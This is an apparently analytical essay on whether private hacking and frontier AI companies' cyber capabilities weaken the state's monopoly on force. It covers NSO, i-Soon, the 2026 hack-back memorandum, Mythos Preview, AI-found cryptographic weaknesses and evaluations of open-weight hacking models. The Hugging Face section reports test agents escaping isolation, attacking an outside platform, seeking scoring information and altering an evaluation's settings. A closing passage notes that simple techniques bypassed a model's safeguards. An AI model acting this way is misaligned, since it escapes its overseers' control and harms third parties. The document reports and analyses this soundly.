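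Such rules make an outage less likely, or at least help officials understand it, but they do not oblige a supplier to keep serving a customer. At Kherson, a reporting rule would have given Ukraine's government no information that its soldiers did not already have. And a company that cuts off a customer because sanctions law requires it has not suffered a security incident.

Contracts can deal with refusal more directly. Kris notes that Britain has changed its procurement rules to require "through-life support", which commits suppliers to maintain what they provide for as long as the government uses it. He also suggests amending the Defense Production Act to pay for alternatives when one supplier dominates a critical capability. In extreme cases, he would regulate a company as a national security utility.

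Kris's first recommendation, though, is to buy from several suppliers, as the Pentagon already does for cloud services. In 2019, it chose Microsoft alone for a contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, but cancelled the contract two years later after a long legal fight. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, divides up to $9 billion of work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Kris accepts that coordinating several suppliers may be less efficient, but he thinks it would give each of them less leverage over the government.

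The benefit against accidents can be very large in theory. Suppose that each of two clouds is down for 0.1 per cent of the year, or nearly nine hours, and that their failures are unrelated:

*share of the year with both down = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds*

Real systems do much worse than this, because a ministry can switch clouds only if it keeps a working copy of its data and programs on both. Contracts with four companies don't provide such a copy. A program built around one company's database may need months of rewriting before it can run on another's. The failures may also be related. Two clouds offer little protection if all the ministry's own computers run the same security software and it fails, as happened at many organisations in July 2024.

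Legal orders are an even clearer example of how several suppliers can fail together. An American sanction binds Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on the same day, so a European customer of all four is hardly safer from it than a customer of one. According to Cybernews, the first three hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. Buying from several suppliers protects a foreign government from such an order only if at least one of them is outside American reach, which is partly why Europe is trying to depend less on American technology. The same limit applies to AI models, which a host state can also order offline.

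Some services have no second supplier of similar quality. Reuters described Starlink's connectivity as unrivalled across the planet, and a government would need years of satellite launches to build an equivalent. In the meantime, a contract helps mainly by making it expensive for the supplier to refuse service. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, called for "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off services to the US government. When Musk threatened to retire a SpaceX spacecraft, NASA's lawyers felt they had to examine whether his remark could count as notice that the company was ending its contract.

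## Whether private hacking breaks the monopoly on force

A hacker uses someone else's equipment without permission, whereas a supplier that cuts off a customer uses its own. Most states forbid hacking by anyone except their own agencies and others they authorise, much as they forbid private violence. But Weber's monopoly covers physical force, so private hackers can break it only if hacking is sometimes physical force.

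### When hacking counts as force

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack on record was an act of war, which he defined as potentially lethal, a means to an end, and political in purpose. He concluded that the known politically motivated attacks were sophisticated versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Code can hurt people only by taking over something dangerous, such as a train or a turbine, so attacks are "bound to be violent only indirectly", a phrase Paul Withers quotes in his review of Rid's later book of the same title.

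In *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013), John Stone replied that Rid had not separated force, violence and lethality carefully enough. An air raid that flattens an empty factory uses force without killing anyone. Stone's distinction fits Weber's definition better, because police officers who break down a door use physical force even if nobody is hurt.

International lawyers judge cyber operations by their effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, written by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. In 2012, the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave the examples of causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and crashing aircraft by disabling air traffic control. Stealing files, in any quantity, does not qualify.

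The Stuxnet worm, which damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed, comes closest to a bombing. Attacks on power grids are harder to classify because lawyers disagree about whether disabling a system without breaking it counts as force. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours. In July 2026, attackers whom American intelligence links to Iran targeted dozens of local water systems in Minnesota, according to KUNC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). Freezing a water company's billing would be a nuisance, but changing the chemical dosing and making people ill would be comparable to poisoning a reservoir.

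The legal test for a "use of force" applies to states, so a gang that blacks out a city for ransom commits a crime but does not meet that test unless it acts for a government. Most private hacking is theft, spying or temporary disruption, and falls well short of physical force. Such hacking can still challenge a state's authority, because the state also claims the right to decide who may break into computers.

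### Delegated, tolerated and independent hackers

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) distinguishes states that delegate work to hackers under tight control, states that support like-minded hackers without instructing them, and states that knowingly ignore hackers they could stop. Florian Egloff's *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares hackers with navies, privateers and pirates. For the monopoly on force, three relations matter most:

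- **Delegated:** the hacker acts on a government's instructions or under its licence.
- **Tolerated:** the hacker acts for himself, and a government that could stop him chooses not to.
- **Independent:** the hacker has no government's permission and risks arrest.

The same hacker can fit two of these descriptions at once. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) notes that in 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting hackers involved in a breach of Yahoo. One of the hackers also broke into other systems for his own profit. The US Treasury says that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the criminal group Evil Corp, carried out projects for the Russian state while his group stole money. The Russian state delegated work to both men and apparently tolerated their thefts. In January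 2022, the FSB arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request, which suggests that Russia can act against such groups when it wants to.

Alejandro Caceres, an American security researcher, is a rare example of an independent hacker who attacked a state. After North Korean spies tried to steal his hacking tools, he retaliated in early 2022 from his home in Florida by repeatedly knocking North Korea's few websites offline. No government had authorised him, and he is not known to have faced charges, so his attacks also seem to have been tolerated.

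### Commercial spyware

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a phone and copy its messages. NSO needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry and says it sells only to government agencies. NSO is therefore a delegated hacker. In Feldman's terms, a customer government authorises the intrusion and NSO supplies it.

In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it with most technology without a licence. The department had concluded that foreign governments used NSO's tools against people including journalists, activists and officials.

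WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, had already sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court rejected this, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In December 2024, a federal judge found NSO liable under American anti-hacking law, and a jury later awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025, the judge limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

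*9 × $444,719 ≈ $4 million*

The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which probably matters more than the damages, since NSO had told the court that such an order could put it out of business. The case shows that a company that hacks with one government's permission can still be held liable in another country's courts.

American policy on spyware has become less consistent. President Biden's March 2023 order forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused. But in 2025, the immigration enforcement agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, and American investors bought control of NSO. That December, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the spyware maker Intellexa. NSO was still on the US blacklist and Biden's order was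 still in force at the start of 2026, so the government seems to object to particular vendors and uses more than to the spyware trade as a whole.

### China's hacking contractors

In February 2024, an unknown person published hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the police, the intelligence services and the army. The files included contracts, product manuals and employees' complaints about their pay. They showed that small companies competed for government work.

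American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. According to the indictment, i-Soon billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency ordered the work, and sometimes i-Soon hacked first and then tried to sell what it had stolen. It dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus.

Chinese officials delegated the work they ordered from i-Soon but at most tolerated its speculative work, since i-Soon chose those victims itself and officials decided only whether to buy. This gave the Chinese state more stolen information than its own staff could collect, but less control over whom its contractors attacked. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by Nikita Shah and Emily Harding, adds that hackers in China's security industry often commit crimes on the side for money.

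### What American companies may do now

American law gives companies much less freedom than i-Soon had. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids anyone to enter a computer without authorisation or deliberately damage it, even if the computer belongs to someone who has just robbed them. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, explain that companies can generally do what they like inside their own networks but take legal risks outside them. A company can set up a fake website and record what an attacker does there, but it may break the law if it plants a program that reports back from the attacker's own machine. A hidden tripwire in a file is lawful on the company's network but may become unlawful if it keeps sending signals after a thief copies the file elsewhere.

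Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a company that strikes back may wreck a university's server or a stranger's laptop. In a shared data centre, it may also disrupt other customers of the same machine. These risks are a reason to keep the line between defending a network and striking back, even though it can look absurd to a victim who knows where the stolen data is.

Companies can still disrupt criminals with a court's help. In 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt a network of hijacked computers that criminals had used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020, it obtained an emergency order to disable the addresses of servers that controlled another such network, Trickbot. A judge decided whether the company could act in both cases, so the state delegated the operations.

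Google announced its own disruption unit in 2026. The law firm Buchalter (2026) describes the unit's mandate as infiltrating and dismantling criminal infrastructure, but according to Kris, Google called the unit defensive. Its record so far fits Google's description better. Raghavan and colleagues report that Google acted against IPIDEA, a large service that routes traffic through household devices, by taking down dozens of web domains with court authorisation and sharing its technical analysis with the police.

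### Proposals to license private hackers

In March 2026, the White House promised in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". Officials at first denied that this meant private attacks. "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," said Thomas Lind, an adviser in the national cyber director's office, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*.

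Five months later, President Trump signed a memorandum that did authorise companies to hack. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. Companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. They may receive information from private clients and propose operations, but the programme's two directors must approve each operation in writing. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that accidentally targets an American, or a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

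The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. By the government's own definition, the hacking they can license is therefore not force. But the memorandum does not ban more violent operations outright, and Tom's Hardware reports that a classified annex covers who may approve them.

Some Republicans in Congress would go further and revive letters of marque. In 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill to license private hackers to attack foreign scam operations, though Uren (2025) expected the bill to fail as written. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a broader bill in July 2026. According to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Lee's office, it would let "digital privateers" raid "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign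 adversaries". The memorandum, by contrast, excludes organisations that are part of a foreign government.

Lee's privateers would split their profits with the government, whereas the memorandum offers no apparent financial reward, according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026). A share of the profits would attract more companies but would also encourage them to attack the richest criminals rather than the most harmful.

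The memorandum's operating procedures were due in mid-October. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not decided how to pay or protect companies.

### The case for authorising companies

The best argument for the programme is that there is too much cybercrime for the government to handle alone. Americans reported more than $20.8 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*. As Hardy summarises Uren's later work, the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency and Cyber Command concentrate on other targets. That leaves many gangs that nobody is trying to disrupt, even though companies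 often know how they operate.

Shah and Harding add that the government already buys hacking tools and services from contractors, but that its rigid purchasing shuts out small specialist firms. The programme could bring those firms in and help the United States compete with China's large market of private suppliers. They suggest starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems sensible, because emptying a wallet is less likely to damage a stranger's computer and the government can return money taken by mistake.

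Private attacks may not reduce crime for long. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode, told NPR that another attacker would always appear. Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department official, thought companies would be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminal groups. If he is right, the programme may mainly give the government more information.

### Misattribution, escalation and liability

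A company may attack the wrong people. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group is independent of any foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is part of one or "wholly operated" under its direction. CSIS describes the memorandum as forbidding attacks on state-associated groups, but the actual prohibition is much narrower. A gang that sometimes works for the FSB and sometimes steals for itself could be an eligible target. However, excluding every group with a possible link to Moscow would protect much of the Russian ransomware industry.

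Such mistakes could start a conflict between states. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that Russia might have to choose between letting a gang suffer and admitting ties to it. He also warned of much greater consequences if a company accidentally hit Russian intelligence officers. International law generally holds a state responsible for people acting on its instructions or under its control, so Russia could treat a contractor's mistake as an American attack. Written approval makes reckless operations less likely, but Washington would find it harder to disown an approved operation that went wrong.

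Retaliation may fall on the company instead. When the FBI and its partners acted against the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a private company would not have that protection. According to CSIS, companies have also said they fear that criminals, particularly drug cartels, would take revenge on their staff.

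The programme's legal basis is uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies, and the administration reads this as covering companies that act for them. Hardy notes that no court has tested that reading, and foreign courts need not accept it. Paul Rosenzweig, who traced the 85 per cent figure for infrastructure ownership, told NPR that the companies' operations would "assuredly" break the laws of many countries. NSO tried and failed to claim its government customers' immunity, which suggests that companies hacking for the US government might not be immune in foreign courts either.

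Shah and Harding recommend that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year. That would make it easier to recruit cautious companies, but if a contractor destroyed a hospital's server, the hospital might have nobody to sue. If the government wants to protect its contractors, it should probably agree to compensate their innocent victims.

### Whether a licence weakens the monopoly

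By Weber's definition, a company in the August programme is much like a licensed guard. The government permits the hacking, sets its limits and can end the contract, and the same act without permission remains a federal crime. Even if an approved operation amounted to physical force, the company would only be supplying force that the state had authorised. Licensed hacking therefore extends the state's power as long as the government really makes the decisions. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, makes a similar argument for CEPA, that governments can mobilise private capability while keeping authority and accountability public.

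But the Dutch East India Company also had a licence, and its government struggled to control it. Communication is faster now, but officials' lack of knowledge could make control similarly difficult. Under the memorandum, a company may find the target, gather the evidence and draft the plan before any official sees it. Officials who cannot check that work can still refuse permission, but they have little basis for doing so. Baldoni warns that public authority "exists only on paper" when a government lacks the technical skill to judge what companies tell it. Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, also expects private operations to complicate oversight, according to the lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026).

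Letters of marque would test the government's control more severely if, like the old ones, they let their holders choose whom to attack. Tolerating private hackers is riskier still, because a state that has set no limits has to rely on threats to restrain them. Independent hackers are criminals in Weber's scheme, unless they become too strong for the police to stop and people start to accept their right to act.

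Weber's monopoly also applies only within a territory. If an American contractor wipes a criminal's server in Amsterdam without Dutch consent, the Dutch government loses some control over who may break into computers in the Netherlands, even though the US government still controls its own hackers.

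## What AI companies' own hacking abilities change

Under the August 2026 programme, an American company needs the government's approval for each operation to hack foreign criminals. But a company that trains a frontier AI model can end up with an advanced hacking ability without asking any government, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

A developer that improves a model for paying programmers tends to make it more useful to hackers too. To repair a program, a model has to read the code, work out how it will handle input its author did not expect, and notice where that differs from what the author intended. Finding a vulnerability takes the same steps, plus working out what an attacker could do with the mistake. Writing an exploit is also programming, with a lot of trial and error.

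States have usually acquired hacking abilities on purpose, by giving an agency a mandate and a budget or by licensing a specialist such as NSO. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a general-purpose language model that happened to be "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", as quoted in The American Bazaar. OpenAI soon had a model of similar strength, which suggests that the ability comes with general progress in AI. Both companies test their models for this ability, so it does not arrive unnoticed, and OpenAI offered a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work.

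### What Mythos Preview could do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos Preview on two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. In longer simulations, it has to carry out an attack with many steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. The simulation result matters more for infrastructure, because an intruder who gets through one weak login page is usually still several steps from anything valuable.

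Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws whose severity they rated high or critical. Anthropic wrote that the difficulty used to be finding flaws, but that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix them.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) judged that Mythos Preview was a real and large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. They thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because spending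 on the search had risen sharply at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and partners with that much help might have found many more flaws with an older model too.

Mythos Preview's lead of seven months over the trend is short, and it may have been shorter in practice. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. Early users also found that people still had to direct the models and check their work. Mythos Preview gave skilled defenders a considerable advantage for a while, so it mattered who those defenders were.

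### A private decision about whose systems to defend

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year and expected others to have similar abilities soon. It set up Project Glasswing to give selected defenders a head start.

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All eleven partners have their headquarters in the United States. One is a bank, and the rest make or maintain technology. None is a government, electricity company, water utility or hospital, although some of these may be among the organisations Anthropic did not name.

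Others learned about the model from the news. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks had begun consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks. In May, Axios described governments and large companies around the world as clamouring for access so that they could see what attackers might soon have. The British institute, by contrast, had been able to test the model. Axios also reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using it by 19 April, even though the Pentagon, which includes the agency, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Reuters could not immediately verify the report about the NSA.

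Anthropic's choice of partners is easy to defend on technical grounds. A fix to Windows or Linux reaches a water company in Poland as well as a bank in New York, so starting with the most widely used software protects many people who have no access to the model. Operators that run old or specialised programs, such as the control software of a pumping station, benefit less because technology companies have little reason to examine those programs. These operators may even be worse off for a time, because attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, then look for organisations that have not installed the fix.

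A government making the same decision might have started with the harm a failure would cause, which would move hospitals and power grids up the list. Unlike Anthropic, it would also have had to explain its choice to a legislature, and perhaps to the companies it left out. Two of Anthropic's chosen partners, Amazon and Google, are among its largest shareholders. A public official with a similar interest would normally have to declare it or step aside. The conflict probably changed little here, since any sensible list would include two companies that run so much of the world's cloud computing.

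There is also an argument for keeping such a decision away from governments, or at least from their intelligence agencies. Anthropic's partners wanted the flaws in their products fixed, whereas the NSA has a reason to keep some flaws secret for its own use, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

The decision became less purely private within two months. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company still set the conditions new members had to meet. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the pace of progress behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

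### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

Most hacking exploits a mistake in one program, which the program's maker can fix. Cryptographic algorithms are the mathematical methods that keep data secret or prove who sent it. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, and the only fix may be to replace the algorithm in all of them.

Governments long had an advantage in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published the idea, and the agency kept its work secret until 1997. Kris expressed a common view when he wrote in April 2026 that states probably still led the field.

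Anthropic published its first notable results in July. Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the standard one. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

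Some of these findings are easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone could run the HAWK attack, which took a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it reduced the effort of an attack in a subtler way. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert may still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

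The more serious findings became public on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) also report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers.

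Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name an algorithm, describe their methods, or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

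The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were without the dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the companies and the administration began in the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

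It is hard to tell how far ahead of governments the companies are. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was "not business as usual", in an article republished by Hindustan Times. Both remarks suggest that the companies had found something the agencies had not. However, an intelligence agency that had known of the weakness for years would have good reason not to admit it. Either way, three companies can now make the kind of discovery that governments used to expect from their own staff or from academics, and governments cannot count on being the first to know.

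### The request to pause

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. One reason for concern, according to VandeHei, is that China might steal the results from companies that are responsible for their own security.

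Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement to mean that they were continuing, because it includes the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, though the companies attributed that point to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but did not say whether they had paused any research. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused.

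Reuters gave the most specific account on 6 December. According to Faisal's summary in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused. Some pause therefore seems likely, though small teams may still be working.

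The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The clearances would probably have the largest effect inside the companies, since the US government normally grants them only to citizens and AI companies employ many foreigners. Requiring clearances would give the state some say over which employees may work on a private company's research.

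### The break-in at Hugging Face

In both of these cases, people decided how to use what a model had found. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and their target was supposed to be inside the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the break-in as inadvertent.

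METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be seeking information on how the test was scored more than the answers. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation.

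OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In its own report in late August, the company acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

OpenAI delegated a test to its agents, and they went beyond it. The incident does not fit the categories of delegated, tolerated and independent hackers, because those all describe people who chose to break in. The Dutch East India Company also went beyond what its government wanted, but the government could summon its directors. A court can't deter an AI agent with prison. The main American anti-hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and that intent is hard to prove against engineers who did not want the intrusion.

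California's claim avoids this difficulty because it concerns the precautions OpenAI took, not whether anyone ordered an attack. Similarly, a factory's owner may have to pay for a chemical leak that nobody intended. If the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to contain their agents, and courts will still be able to hold someone responsible. But a lawsuit comes after the damage. That may be tolerable when the victim is a website for developers, but much less so when it is a hospital or a power grid.

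An intrusion abroad that nobody ordered would be harder to resolve. If AI agents running in California broke into a foreign ministry, the foreign government would have no hacker to extradite and could not easily hold the United States responsible for an attack that no American official had ordered. It might also refuse to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

### State arsenals or suppliers

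These events can be interpreted in two ways. One is that frontier AI companies now hold something like a state's cyber arsenal. Their models write exploits, their researchers know of weaknesses in encryption that they will not describe in public, and the NSA has had to ask them for restraint. The other is that these companies are suppliers of an unusually dangerous product who report what they find to their government and mostly do as it asks.

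An arsenal is normally a stock kept for use. Intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret because a flaw loses its value once the maker has fixed it. Anthropic gave its model to the organisations best able to fix flaws, which left fewer for anyone to exploit, including Anthropic. The cryptographic findings are closer to a stockpile, since the companies are keeping them secret and replacing the affected methods will take years. But they told a government about the findings and are urging everyone to stop using those methods. Nothing suggests that either company has deliberately used these abilities to break into someone else's systems. They do have the capacity to fill an arsenal, which Kello thought large technology companies could develop if they chose to.

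The companies' choices are more informative when they involved giving something up. A company gives up little by reporting a weakness to the government, and doing so protects it from blame later. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview off the market, and no government is known to have asked for that. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The pause in cryptography research meant losing time in a field where all three companies were progressing quickly.

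This record favours reading the companies as suppliers, but they were not choosing freely. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that people at leading companies said they were cooperating with the White House, and that they saw a need to do so to avoid "more draconian steps". The Pentagon had already shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, what it could do to a company that refused. Fear of punishment and a sense of public duty would have led to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

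The government may also be less well informed than the supplier reading implies. Washington learned of the weaknesses because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them, and neither company mentioned a law that required it to do so. In China, a company must report a software flaw in its products to the state within 48 hours. In August, an NSA official would not say whether any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased model, according to Defense One (2026). The agency also relies on the companies' products for some of its work. When the administration restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA lost access to it, Defense One reported, though they may have kept earlier versions.

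The Hugging Face break-in counts against both readings because they depend on the company controlling what its models do. OpenAI had a serious command problem, as a state would if it lost control of hundreds of its own hackers for even a short time.

The view of the companies as suppliers also describes their relations with only one government. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the United States, and they mention no other state in their statement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those were questions for the NSA.

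## Whether advanced capability spreads or stays with a few firms

The US government benefits from hearing about such discoveries first only while it can influence the companies that make them. If anyone can download a model that does the same work, the government's influence over OpenAI and Anthropic matters much less, and so does the companies' power to choose who gets access. That would favour the view that power is spreading. If the strongest abilities stay on a few companies' computers, the view that power is concentrating in those companies is more plausible, and their host state can still control the abilities through them.

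Researchers usually measure the spread of advanced capability by the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before then. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks.

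ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. With no successes in 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7 per cent, still far below the closed models' 49 per cent.

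The other task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to the network at the start, built in a route for the attack, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms, and nobody was defending the network. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-guarded electricity company. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would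 get less help from those models than their scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators called the results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Newer open-weight models

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but the model did not lead for long. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing its weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits on its own and that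 simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

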